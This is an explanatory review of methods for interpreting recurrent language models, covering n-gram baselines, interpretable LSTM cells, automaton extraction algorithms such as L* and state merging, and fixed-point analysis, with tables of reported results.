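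They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler design with gates but no separate memory cell), with one to three layers and about 50,000 to 1.3 million weights. LSTMs and GRUs clearly beat the plain networks, and two layers generally beat one. A three-layer GRU had the lowest loss on each text, and the best LSTM's loss was slightly higher. Their n-gram models used Kneser-Ney smoothing and predicted each character from the previous 1 to 20.

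The paper doesn't give the unit of its losses, but they appear to use natural logarithms. Its bigram model's loss of 2.70 on the Linux code would then be 3.90 bits, close to the 3.76 bits per byte that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich found for a bigram model on other source code. The table below converts the losses to BPC, assuming natural logarithms, and shows what share of the best network's improvement over uniform guessing each model achieves.

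| Model | *War and Peace*, BPC | Share | Linux kernel, BPC | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 6.44 | 0% | 6.66 | 0% |
| n-gram, 1 character back | 3.46 | 61% | 3.90 | 51% |
| n-gram, 3 characters back | 2.19 | 87% | 2.08 | 84% |
| n-gram, 5 characters back | 1.78 | 95% | 1.58 | 93% |
| n-gram, 9 characters back | 1.72 | 97% | 1.35 | 97% |
| n-gram, 20 characters back | 1.72 | 97% | 1.28 | 98% |
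| Best recurrent network | 1.55 | 100% | 1.20 | 100% |

A lookup table with no memory beyond 20 characters achieves 97% or 98% of the best network's improvement over guessing. But the table's file takes up 3 gigabytes, compared with 11 megabytes for the largest network. On the novel, looking back more than seven characters doesn't improve the score, while on the code the scores keep improving up to 20 characters.

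A hand-built model that recovers 98% of a network's improvement over uniform guessing may therefore have captured nothing specific to a recurrent network. The best networks beat the tables by 0.17 bits per character on the novel and 0.09 on the code. These gaps may overstate the networks' advantage, because Kneser-Ney smoothing was designed for words, and Karpathy and his co-authors warn that it may not be the best choice for characters.

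An LSTM also learned short-range statistics first. Karpathy and his co-authors measured the divergence between its predictions during training and those of small feedforward networks that each see a fixed number of preceding characters. The LSTM was at first closest to the network that sees one character, then to those that see two, three and four in turn.

### The cells that track quotes and line length

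The LSTM's advantage over the 20-character table was greatest on characters that depend on distant context. On the Linux code these included brackets, semicolons and tabs. On *War and Peace* the character with the largest advantage was the carriage return, which ends a line about every 70 characters, so predicting it requires counting more characters than the table covers. For closing braces in the code, the LSTM's advantage grew with the distance to the opening brace, up to about 60 characters. Beyond that, one version of the paper describes a slow decline and another describes a plateau.

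Karpathy and his co-authors coloured the text by the value of each memory cell and found some cells with an obvious pattern. One cell's value started high on each line and decayed with every character. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments and strings, or inside "if" conditions, and one grew stronger with indentation depth. The quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though training sent error signals back only 100 steps. The researchers suggest that it learned from shorter quotations and generalised to longer ones.

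These cells suggest an obvious first hand-built model, an n-gram table plus a quotation flag and a line counter. But the evidence for them is visual. The paper doesn't report how disabling a cell changes the loss, so it doesn't show how many of the 0.17 bits any of them accounts for. Most cells also had no such interpretation. *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models* (Krakovna and Doshi-Velez, 2016) gives the interpretable share as around 10%.

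Later work found more single units with interpretable roles. *Character Eyes* (2019) reports that Radford and colleagues found a unit that tracked the sentiment of the text in a character-level model, although the model wasn't trained to do this. In *Tabula nearly rasa*, Hahn and Baroni (2019) trained networks on text without spaces between words and found a unit that marked word boundaries. They tested it with a classifier rather than by eye, and in German, a classifier using only this LSTM unit found boundaries better than one using the whole hidden layer.

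A unit's apparent role can still be wrong. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, describe a unit that peaks at the ends of words, as a predictor of the next space would. But it didn't peak at a closing bracket, which should also predict a space, and its correlation with the probability the model gave to a space was only 0.08. They concluded that it more likely marks the end of a familiar string. A hand-built model that used this unit to predict spaces would have the wrong mechanism.

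In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a modern counterpart of the line counter: how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transformer, places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model's average internal states for counts of 1 to 150 characters so far on the line form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A simple linear readout still recovers the count almost perfectly (R² of 0.985), so an accurate readout does not imply a single counter. Deleting those six dimensions did substantial harm only where the next token was a newline, and overwriting them with the values for a different count changed where the model broke the line. A cell that looks like a counter may therefore be one visible part of a representation spread over many cells. It is unknown whether this was true of the 2015 LSTM, and results from a transformer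 are weak evidence about it.

### What the network still got wrong

Karpathy and his co-authors also sorted the mistakes of their best LSTM on *War and Peace*. They counted an error whenever the network gave the actual character a probability below 1/2, which happened for about 140,000 of 330,000 test characters, or 42%. They then removed errors in stages, each time asking what kind of help would have fixed them:

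- 18% were characters that at least one n-gram model, looking back one to nine characters, gave a probability above 1/2.
- 6% were in words that had already appeared in the recent text.
- 9% were in words that were rare or absent in the training text.
- 37% came straight after a space, a quotation mark or a newline, where the network had to guess a new word.

The remaining errors, about 30%, were on punctuation or had no clear pattern. The order of the stages affects the percentages, because an error that two kinds of help could fix counts only towards the earlier one. The percentages are also shares of errors rather than bits, so a character given probability 0.49 counts as much as one given 0.001, although its log loss is about 1 bit instead of 10.

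The 0.17-bit gap between the best network and the 20-character table is a net figure. The first category shows that the network did somewhat worse than the tables on short-range patterns, which it more than made up for elsewhere, so the gap can't be read as the value of long-range memory. A cleaner way to measure the value of a quotation flag would be to add it to the table and see how much the score improves.

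A faithful hand-built model should also reproduce the LSTM's errors. If the LSTM failed to predict the name "Mary" the first time it appeared, it nearly always failed again the second time, in almost the same way. The hand-built model should therefore have no memory for recent names, even though such a memory would improve its score.

Larger networks mainly improved at the short-range prediction that n-gram tables already do. An LSTM with about 50,000 weights made 44,000 more errors than the best LSTM, which had 26 times as many weights, and 36,000 of the extra errors were in the n-gram category. The larger network seems to use much of its capacity for short-range statistics, so a hand-built model will need some equivalent of a large table to get near the network's score, however well it handles quotes and brackets.

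### Hidden Markov models as stand-ins

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez tried to describe a two-layer character-level LSTM with a much smaller model, a 20-state hidden Markov model fitted to the LSTM's recorded hidden states. For comparison, they fitted other hidden Markov models directly to the text. They also built hybrids in which a one-layer LSTM and a hidden Markov model both feed the output layer, and the LSTM learns to fill in what the Markov model misses.

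They report the average log-likelihood per character on validation text, apparently in natural logarithms. BPC is in brackets.

| Model | Shakespeare | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model of LSTM states, 20 states | -2.74 (3.95) | not reported |
| Markov model of text, 10 states | -2.69 (3.88) | -2.76 (3.98) |
| Markov model of text, 20 states | -2.50 (3.61) | -2.55 (3.68) |
| LSTM, 5 units | -2.41 (3.48) | -2.54 (3.66) |
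| Hybrid, 5 units and 10 states | -2.30 (3.32) | -2.33 (3.36) |
| Hybrid, 5 units and 20 states | -2.26 (3.26) | -2.25 (3.25) |
| LSTM, 10 units | -2.23 (3.22) | -2.17 (3.13) |
| LSTM, 20 units | -2.03 (2.93) | -1.88 (2.71) |
| Hybrid, 20 units and 20 states | -2.02 (2.91) | -1.85 (2.67) |

On Shakespeare, the Markov model fitted to the LSTM's hidden vectors did worse than one fitted to the text with half as many states. On newspaper text, it also did worse than both models fitted to the text. One likely reason is that it was fitted to reproduce the hidden vectors, and the largest differences between those vectors need not be the ones that matter for predicting the next character. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez give no score for the two-layer LSTM itself (M), so the share of the gap closed can't be calculated.

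In the hybrids, adding a 20-state Markov model to a 5-unit LSTM improves the score by 0.22 bits per character on Shakespeare and 0.42 on the Linux code, but adding it to a 20-unit LSTM improves the score by only 0.01 and 0.04. The larger LSTM apparently already has most of the information that the Markov model could supply, though that doesn't show that it works like a Markov model internally. The hybrids don't use parameters more efficiently either. On Shakespeare, the hybrid with 5 units and 20 states has 2,165 parameters and scores slightly worse than a plain 10-unit LSTM with 2,130.

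This comparison doesn't include a simple n-gram model. Karpathy et al. report 2.82 BPC on Linux code for one that looks back two characters, which is better than every model in the table except the two with 20 units. The comparison with their score is rough because the two papers used differently prepared code, but it suggests that these networks were too small for us to learn much from them about the LSTMs that people used in practice.

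### Baselines with an adjustable reach

The ideal baseline for testing an account of long-range memory would predict as well as possible from a chosen amount of context and use none of the earlier text. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a family of models close to this ideal, called tree-grams. A tree-gram predicts a token (a word or piece of a word) from the n - 1 tokens before it. It merges neighbouring positions layer by layer, combining the whole context in about log2 n layers. The setting n controls the context length, and d controls how much information each position can hold. Gradient descent sets the weights, so a tree-gram is not a hand-built model, and its internal values are unlabelled.

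Das and colleagues trained tree-grams on 529 million tokens of TinyStories, simple machine-written children's stories, and compared them with other models given the same amount of context. Tree-grams matched count-based models at small n and beat them at larger n. By n = 8, 60% of the token sequences in the training data occurred only once, so count-based models had few repeated sequences to learn from. A longest-match model mixed with single-token frequencies improved up to n = 4, then got worse and levelled off, because long exact matches are rare. The best of three tensor-network models, which compress the table of probabilities algebraically, trailed the tree-gram by 0.19 nats per token at n = 3 and by 0.95 at n = 32.

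Deep transformers and other large sequence models were no better than tree-grams up to about n = 8, but did better beyond that. These models had about six times as much training, but deep transformers with the same number of weights and training steps as the tree-grams also did better at longer contexts. Tree-grams are therefore a strong baseline mainly for short contexts. A researcher would have to train a tree-gram on characters to compare it with a character-level network, because losses per token are not directly comparable with BPC.

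The comparison also included a weighted automaton estimated from substring counts by a spectral method. It barely improved with more context and did worse than raw trigram counts. Ayache and colleagues used spectral extraction to get automata that scored close to their networks on most of 48 artificial languages, so success on such languages is a poor predictor of performance on ordinary prose. Some of the failure may come from the vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, which makes most substrings rare. An alphabet of 87 characters would reduce this problem.

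## How is an automaton extracted from a trained network?

An extraction algorithm takes a trained network and returns a finite-state machine that approximates it, so nobody has to guess the mechanism first. Researchers have built such algorithms since the early 1990s. Some use the network's hidden states, some use only its outputs on chosen strings, and some use the text it generates.

Most of this work concerns acceptors, which are networks that accept or reject a string instead of predicting the next character. The standard test is the Tomita grammars, seven languages over a two-letter alphabet, each recognisable by an automaton with at most five states. One contains every string without three 0s in a row, and another contains every string with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. For an acceptor, fidelity usually means the percentage of test strings that the automaton and the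 network classify the same way.

### Grouping hidden states

The oldest method relies on the fact that hidden states with the same role often lie close together. It divides the space of hidden states into regions and treats each region as one state of the automaton. To find the transitions, a search starts from the network's initial hidden state, feeds in each character of the alphabet, and records which region each new hidden state falls in. It repeats this from each new region it reaches. The network's answer for the first hidden state found in a region becomes the answer for the whole region.

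To extract an automaton, Omlin and Giles (1996) cut each dimension of the hidden state into q equal intervals, using networks with eight hidden units. This gives q^n regions for n units, so a network with 50 units has 2^50 regions even when q is 2. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried this method on networks with 50 to 500 units that had learned random ten-state languages. The search was still incomplete after 1,000 seconds. The automata often had over 60,000 states, yet they covered almost none of the test strings of length 1,000. They often agreed with the network on more than 99% of the strings they covered, but with so many regions, each hidden state may have been the only one in its region.

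Clustering keeps the number of regions small. The k-means algorithm sorts a sample of recorded hidden states into k clusters, each centered on its average. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, used a version that takes a vote over the hidden states in each cluster to decide whether the cluster accepts and where each character leads. With k set to 20, this method found the correct automaton for six of the seven Tomita grammars. For the seventh, it returned a single-state automaton that agreed with the network on 57% of strings.

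Grouping can also produce probabilities. According to Suresh and colleagues, Tiño and Vojtek estimated a transition probability for each region, and Lecorvé and Motlicek did something similar with an LSTM language model.

### Kolen's objection

John Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that the finite-state machine may be an artefact of grouping the hidden states. Two hidden states can be close together and still drift apart over the following characters, so one automaton state may combine hidden states that later diverge. Researchers can also extract quite different machines from the same network by drawing the group boundaries differently.

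Suppose a network's hidden state is a position on a circle of circumference 1, and every character moves it forward by 0.6. The network outputs "even" in the first half of the circle and "odd" in the second. Starting from 0, it visits 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, then returns to 0. A researcher who groups the positions by halves will see that the first character moves the network from 0 to the second half, and the next moves it from 0.6 back to the first half. The search ends there and returns a two-state machine that alternates between "even" and "odd".

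This machine matches the network on every string of up to four characters. After five characters, the network is back at 0 and outputs "even", but the machine outputs "odd". The network's position repeats every five characters, and splitting the positions into halves produced a machine that tracks parity instead. Five regions would give the correct machine. If the step were an irrational number, the network would never return to the same position, and no finite number of regions would be enough.

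An extracted automaton therefore needs testing against the network on strings that played no part in the grouping, especially longer ones.

### Learning by queries

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav built a test of this kind into the extraction. They used L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks a proposed automaton and returns a counterexample, a string the automaton misclassifies, if one exists.

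L* keeps a table with a row for each string it has tried and a column for each ending it has added. Each cell holds the network's output for the string followed by the ending. L* assigns strings with identical rows to the same state until it finds an ending that gives them different outputs.

For example, L* can extract an automaton from a network that accepts strings with an odd number of 1s. It first queries the empty string, which the network rejects, and then each one-character extension. The network also rejects 0, which therefore shares a state with the empty string, but accepts 1, which needs its own state. L* then queries the extensions of 1. The network accepts 10, which shares a state with 1, and rejects 11, which shares a state with the empty string. After these five membership queries, every extension has a state, so L* can propose the parity machine, a two-state automaton in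 which 0 leaves the state unchanged and 1 switches it.

Now suppose that the network has learned parity badly and rejects every string with three or more 1s. Its answers to the same five queries are identical, so L* proposes the same machine. The string 111 is a counterexample, because the machine accepts it and the network rejects it. From this L* works out that the ending "1" separates two strings that it had treated alike, and adds a column for it:

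| String | Network's answer | Answer with 1 added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | reject | accept | A |
| 0 | reject | accept | A |
| 1 | accept | reject | B |
| 10 | accept | reject | B |
| 11 | reject | reject | C |
| 110 | reject | reject | C |
| 111 | reject | reject | C |

The string 11 no longer matches the empty string, so it gets its own state, a third one, which the automaton can never leave. The new automaton accepts strings with exactly one 1, just as the network does. If a network tracked parity through ten 1s and then rejected everything, its automaton would need eleven states.

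A network can answer a membership query by reading the string, but it can't answer an equivalence query, because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss et al. approximate the answer with a second automaton, which they make by grouping the network's hidden states into regions. At first, all hidden states belong to one region. The method explores the two automata in parallel until a single region corresponds to two different L* states. The L* automaton must accept some ending from one of those states and reject it from the other, so the method appends that ending to the strings that led to the two states and runs the extended strings through the network. If the network and the L* automaton classify one of these strings differently, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the region was too coarse, and a classifier splits it in two.

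Every counterexample is a string that the network has classified, so a bad grouping can't add states to the final automaton. This removes part of Kolen's worry, but the two automata may still agree with each other and both be wrong about the network.

The method found the correct automaton for every network trained on the Tomita grammars, taking under two seconds each time. For the random ten-state languages, Weiss and colleagues report average agreement of at least 99.8%, even on strings of length 1,000. Most of the automata extracted for these languages had 10 or 11 states, though one had 155.

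They also tried balanced parentheses, a language that no finite automaton can recognise exactly. Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the automaton. For a GRU, the extracted automaton handled nesting to depth 8 and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the network's training strings. When they looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automaton reached only depth 2 and 87.12% agreement. One counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

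The method failed on an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network had made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that the network accepted the invalid address "25.net". After about three minutes L* proposed a 134-state automaton that did little better than chance on the training strings, and the extraction then ran out of time. The email language is regular and fairly simple, but the researchers suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for a small automaton to represent.

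### Queries about probabilities

A next-character predictor gives a distribution instead of a yes or no, and two strings almost never lead to exactly the same distribution. Plain L* would therefore keep adding states. Weiss and colleagues' 2019 method treats two probabilities as equal if they differ by at most a tolerance t. Each cell of the table holds the probability of the last character of an ending, given everything before it. Whole-string probabilities are close to zero for all long strings, so using them would make those strings look alike.

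Because of the tolerance, two strings can both match a third without matching each other. With t = 0.1, for example, a probability of 0.50 matches 0.58, and 0.58 matches 0.66, but 0.50 doesn't match 0.66. The algorithm therefore splits its groups until every pair of strings in a group matches and each character leads all the strings in a group to the same group. It then sets each state's probabilities to the average over the strings in its group, weighted by how likely each string is.

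The result is always a deterministic automaton with valid probabilities. Even if the extraction stops early, the automaton's next-character probabilities are within t of the network's for every string in the table. For other strings the guarantee is only statistical, because an equivalence query samples up to 500 strings from the network and the automaton.

This guarantee limits the difference between two probabilities, while bits per character depend on their ratio. If the network gives a character probability 0.1 and the automaton gives it 0.001, they are within a tolerance of 0.1, but the automaton's loss is 6.6 bits higher whenever that character occurs. The choice of t also matters a great deal in larger alphabets, where most probabilities are small. On one language with 20 symbols, t = 0.1 produced a single-state automaton that passed the equivalence query, even though its most likely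 next symbol differed from the network's at 37.6% of positions. With t = 0.05 and no cut-off for rare strings, the automaton had 152 states and differed at 9.3% of positions.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Query learning requires running the network on new strings, while state merging works from a fixed set of strings and the hidden states the network produced while processing them. Merrill and Tsilivis first build a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for each distinct prefix of the strings. They label each state with the network's output and hidden state at that point. The tree reproduces the network's outputs on these strings but can't handle any others.

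Two states then merge if they have the same answer and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 1 - κ, for a small κ). The merged state keeps the transitions of both. In a parity network, for example, the states for the empty string, 0 and 11 should merge. Merging turns branches of the tree into loops, so the automaton can read strings of any length. A standard minimisation step then removes any redundant states.

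With 300 strings of length 10 and a threshold of κ = 0.01, Merrill and Tsilivis recovered the correct automaton for the first six Tomita grammars on every run. They tested agreement on 1,000 strings of up to 50 characters. For the seventh grammar, average agreement was 99.62%, and three of five runs gave exactly the correct automaton. On the second grammar, which contains only repetitions of "ab", raising the threshold to κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string.

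All of their networks reached 100% accuracy within one or two passes through the training data, but further training made extraction easier. The network trained on the sixth grammar made no errors after either two or 20 passes, but after 20 it yielded a correct automaton from far fewer strings. The automata also tended to have fewer states before minimisation as training went on. Training seems to pull redundant hidden states together, much as van Rossem and Saxe observed in their parity networks.

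Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that this happens because longer training increases the weights. Large weights push each hidden unit towards -1 or 1, and a network whose units take only these two values is a finite automaton. They prove that if two hidden states are close enough to such values and to each other, they represent the same state of that automaton. For 100 units and κ = 0.01, their bound requires each hidden state, scaled to length 1, to lie within about 0.03 of its limiting value. They call the explanation speculative and tested only simple recurrent networks. An LSTM can also count in its memory cell, so they expect a finite automaton to approximate it at best.

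*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends state merging to networks that read real numbers instead of characters. In a lattice automaton, each transition carries a range of inputs, such as all numbers from 0 to 10, and each state records a range of hidden states. When two states merge, their ranges widen to cover both. The paper reports 100% fidelity on the seven Tomita grammars and on seven numerical versions, in which numbers from 0 to 10 replace one letter and negative numbers down to -10 replace the other.

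The numerical versions are easier than they sound because the user has to divide the inputs into classes beforehand, and dividing them at zero makes each number act as one of two letters. The automata had the same numbers of states as those for the original grammars. One of the original networks was 99.89% accurate, yet the three-state automaton for its language had 100% fidelity, so the fidelity test apparently included none of the strings that the network got wrong. Slimi and colleagues leave real-world tasks to later work.

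### Spectral and regression methods

A weighted automaton keeps a list of numbers, one for each state, so it doesn't have to be in one state at a time. For each character it reads, it multiplies the list by a matrix. Spectral extraction uses linear algebra to find these matrices.

The extraction starts from a Hankel matrix, which has a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending. The entry in row u and column v is the network's weight for the string uv. The rank of this matrix is the number of rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding. For the full infinite matrix, the rank equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton that computes the weights.

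For parity, we can use the empty string and 1 as both rows and columns. If strings with an odd number of 1s have weight 1 and those with an even number have weight 0, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the rank is two and the automaton needs two states. If the odd strings have weight -1 and the even strings have weight 1, the rows are (1, -1) and (-1, 1). The second row is -1 times the first, so the rank is one and a single state is enough. Inserting a 1 between each beginning and ending shows how reading a 1 changes that state. Every entry changes sign, so reading a 1 multiplies the state's number by -1, as in the one-state parity automaton described earlier.

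The Hankel matrix of a trained network usually has full rank, so the algorithm uses a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into components ordered by size. It keeps the k largest components and uses them to solve for one transition matrix per character. The user chooses k and which string beginnings and endings to include in the Hankel matrix.

This procedure can produce weights that are negative or don't sum to 1, so Ayache and colleagues had to replace negative weights before computing perplexity ratios. According to Weiss and colleagues, quadratic weighted automata with normalised weights can fix this. The states are also harder to interpret than those of a deterministic automaton, because after most strings the automaton is in a combination of several states.

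Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020) combined this algebra with queries in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*. Their method is a weighted version of L*, in which a new row needs no new state if it is a combination of existing rows. To search for counterexamples, they use regression to learn a function from the network's hidden states to the automaton's lists of numbers. They use this function to choose which strings to try first and when to stop exploring an area. A string is a counterexample if the network's and automaton's outputs differ by more than a set tolerance.

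On networks trained to imitate random weighted automata, the extracted automata were more accurate than those from a direct adaptation of the existing algorithm. They also ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks. On a weighted version of balanced parentheses, Okudono and colleagues again got a good approximation only up to a limited depth. These networks output one number for a whole string, so the results provide only weak evidence of how well the method would reproduce next-character predictions.

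### Choosing the best probabilities for given states

Suresh and colleagues separate the choice of states from the choice of probabilities. The user supplies an automaton without probabilities, and their algorithm finds the ones that minimise the divergence from the network. It samples text from the network and runs the automaton over it. At each position, it adds the network's probabilities for every possible next symbol to a running total for the automaton's current state. If c(x, q) is the total for symbol x in state q, the best probabilities are

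E(x | q) = c(x, q) / Σ_y c(y, q)

Each state predicts the average of the network's predictions at the positions where the automaton is in that state. Many language-model automata have failure transitions, which move to a shorter context when the current one has no entry for the next symbol. No simple formula exists for these automata, so Suresh and colleagues use a numerical search, which might stop before reaching the best answer.

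Consider an automaton with the two parity states, extracted from the network that loses track of parity after ten 1s. For simplicity, the positions come from Even-process text rather than text that the network generated. The network gives a 0 probability zero in 31 of every 32 visits to "odd", and probability 1/2 in the other one. The automaton should therefore give a 0 in "odd" the average probability, 1/64. The divergence on this text is then about 0.03 bits per character, compared with 0.09 when smoothing gives the forbidden 0 a probability of one in a million. No choice of probabilities can remove the remaining 0.03 bits, because the two states don't record whether a run has passed ten.

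For a hand-built automaton, this gives the proposed states their best chance of matching the network, so any remaining divergence counts against the states.

The extraction methods differ in whether they return valid probabilities:

| Method | What it returns | Valid probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| State grouping | Yes/no automaton, or transition frequencies | Only when it estimates frequencies |
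| L* and state merging | Yes/no automaton | No probabilities |
| L* with a tolerance | Deterministic probabilistic automaton | Guaranteed |
| Spectral extraction | Weighted automaton | Not guaranteed |
| Regression | Weighted automaton | Not guaranteed |
| Divergence minimisation | The user's automaton with probabilities added | Guaranteed |

### From network to Python

Even with a perfect automaton, the reader still has to work out what the states mean. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate part of this step with MIPS, a system that turns a recurrent network into a finite-state machine and then into a short Python program.

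MIPS first trains networks of many sizes on a task and looks for the smallest that performs it perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes, for example by choosing new coordinates for the hidden state and rounding weights that are nearly whole numbers. Next it clusters the hidden states and tries to interpret the clusters as data. Two, four or eight clusters may encode one, two or three bits, while clusters that form a regular grid may encode whole numbers. The network's update rule then becomes a lookup table over bits or numbers, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

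For parity, MIPS found a network with one hidden number and produced a program that stores one bit and replaces it with the exclusive-or of itself and the new character. It also recovered the usual carry-bit method from a network that added binary numbers. The researchers then used the program verifier Dafny to prove that the recovered program correctly adds any two ten-bit numbers.

MIPS produced a program with 100% accuracy for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark included only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures were failures of extraction. In some, noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, and no simple formula fitted it. In others, such as finding the most common number so far, the network seemed to compute with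 continuous quantities rather than discrete states. MIPS solved addition modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8.

The bit search also grows very quickly. MIPS tries every assignment of bit patterns to clusters, which is 40,320 for three bits and about 21 trillion for four. Because MIPS trains its own networks and picks the smallest, its success rate doesn't measure how often it could explain a network that someone else had trained. Michaud and colleagues present MIPS as a modest first attempt.

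### Small languages and natural text

Nearly all of the high fidelity figures come from networks that had learned small regular languages almost perfectly. Agreeing with such a network is nearly the same as recognising the language correctly, so an extraction algorithm can score close to 100% by finding that language, without capturing anything peculiar to the network. The email network is a harder test because the automaton also had to reproduce the network's errors.

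In 2019, Weiss and colleagues compared their probabilistic query method with spectral extraction and n-gram models on next-symbol predictors. The predictors were LSTMs trained on ten languages from SPiCe, a 2016 prediction competition. The n-gram models, which are probabilistic automata whose states are the last few symbols, were built from five million samples of each network's output. Word error rate is the share of positions where the extracted model and the network differ on the most likely next symbol. NDCG5 is the ranking score described earlier, where 1 is perfect. The figures for spectral extraction and n-grams are the best over several sizes.

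| SPiCe language (alphabet size) | Error rate, queries | Error rate, spectral | Error rate, n-gram | NDCG5, queries | NDCG5, n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (4) | 8.4% | 5.3% | 9.6% | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| 1 (20) | 9.3% | 31.9% | 33.7% | 0.971 | 0.897 |
| 2 (10) | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% | 0.972 | 0.894 |
| 3 (10) | 32.7% | 46.6% | 46.0% | 0.928 | 0.847 |
| 4 (33) | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% | 0.829 | 0.968 |
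| 6 (60) | 59.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% | 0.644 | 0.888 |
| 7 (20) | 62.6% | 80.1% | 44.1% | 0.642 | 0.812 |
| 9 (11) | 50.3% | 30.3% | 12.3% | 0.721 | 0.961 |
| 10 (20) | 65.1% | 84.5% | 34.8% | 0.593 | 0.845 |
| 14 (27) | 44.2% | 53.1% | 7.9% | 0.716 | 0.977 |

Languages 0 to 3 are small and synthetic, and the query method is clearly the best on three of them. The other six include natural language, software and biological sequences, and the n-gram model is easily the best on all six, partly because it is larger. The query method had a limit of 5,000 strings in its table and stopped at about 5,000 states on each of these six, while the best n-gram tables had between about 45,000 and 187,000 entries. A table that large explains very little, but a smaller automaton has to perform nearly as well before anyone treats it as a description of the network.

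The n-gram models did worse than the query method on three languages designed to need unlimited memory, one of which depends on the parity of the 0s and 1s so far. The query method recovered the correct states for all three, with four, five and nine states, and had an error rate of zero, while the best n-gram models chose a different symbol from the network at 12% to 19% of positions. Query learning therefore works well when a few states carry information over long distances and badly when prediction depends on many local patterns, and natural text has both properties.

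The results on word prediction are no better. On news text, Suresh and colleagues' automaton reached a perplexity of 140.8, compared with 60.5 for the LSTM and 144.4 for an ordinary trigram model trained on the same text without the network. Measured in bits, the automaton closed only about 3% of the gap between the trigram model and the LSTM. A trigram model built from 32 million sentences that the LSTM had generated scored 151.8, which is worse than training on the real text. On the Polish version of the European Parliament's proceedings, the best fitted automaton reached 177.0, compared with 185.5 for the trigram model. This improvement is about twice as large as the one on news text, but still less than 0.1 bits per word.

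Suresh and colleagues also tried a much larger automaton, with 11 million entries taken from the three-word sequences in the test text. With probabilities fitted to the LSTM, it reached a perplexity of 81, which is 0.42 bits per word worse than the LSTM. This isn't a fair prediction score, because the list of sequences contains information about the test text. But it suggests that much of the smaller automaton's gap came from missing word sequences and not only from its two-word memory.

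## How is a mechanism read from hidden states and weights?

An extracted automaton records the transitions between states, but not how the network's weights produce them. To find that out, researchers study the update rule. They look for hidden states that the update barely changes, work out how the network behaves near them, and check what information the hidden states contain.

### Fixed points and eigenvalues

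A fixed point is a hidden state h* that the update leaves unchanged while the input x stays constant, so h* = f(h*, x). In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) explored the idea that these points, and the network's behaviour near them, can reveal how a trained recurrent network computes. A stable fixed point can serve as a memory because nearby states move towards it. An unstable one, which nearby states move away from, may mark the border between two memories.

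A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show the method:

h_t = tanh(w h_(t-1) + v x_t)

With no input, 0 is a fixed point because tanh(0) = 0. The tanh curve is almost straight near 0, so each step multiplies a small state by about w. This multiplier is the eigenvalue, λ. If w is 0.99, a small push from an input loses 1% of its size at every step. The number of steps it takes to shrink to 37% of its original size (1/e) is

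τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

This gives about 100 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.99, 9.5 for 0.9 and 1.4 for 0.5. A unit with an eigenvalue near 1 can add up its inputs over a long stretch of text, because the effect of each input has barely faded when the next one arrives.

With w = 1.5, the same unit stores one bit instead of a running total. Now 0 is unstable, and any small nonzero state grows until it settles near 0.86 or -0.86. The eigenvalue at both points is about 0.39, so the unit recovers quickly from small disturbances.

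These estimates hold only close to the fixed point. With w = 0.99, the eigenvalue predicts that a state of 0.5 will fade to 0.18 after 100 steps. The real unit falls to 0.06, because tanh shrinks large values more than small ones.

In a network with N units, an N-by-N matrix called the Jacobian takes the place of w. Its entries give the change in each unit's new value for a small change in each old value. The matrix only scales the state along certain directions, called eigenvectors, each with its own scaling factor λ, called an eigenvalue. Complex eigenvalues also rotate the state. After k steps, the part of an input along an eigenvector has been multiplied by λ^k. Directions with eigenvalues near 1 in size therefore hold the long-term memory, while the parts of the input along directions with much smaller eigenvalues soon fade.

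To find the fixed points, a researcher keeps the weights unchanged and uses gradient descent to search for hidden states that minimise

q = (1/N) ||h - f(h, x)||²

The search starts from many states that the network visits in normal use. A tiny q shows only that the state is moving slowly, so the state may not be at a fixed point. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that the states of looped language models, which are transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, tend to approach fixed points as the number of repetitions grows. But *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that one such model, Ouro, takes smaller and smaller steps without reaching a fixed point.

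In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026), a recurrent image classifier had only stable fixed points. An untrained copy did too, so stability isn't evidence of learning. Before calling any structure a learned mechanism, a researcher needs to check whether an untrained copy of the model also has it.

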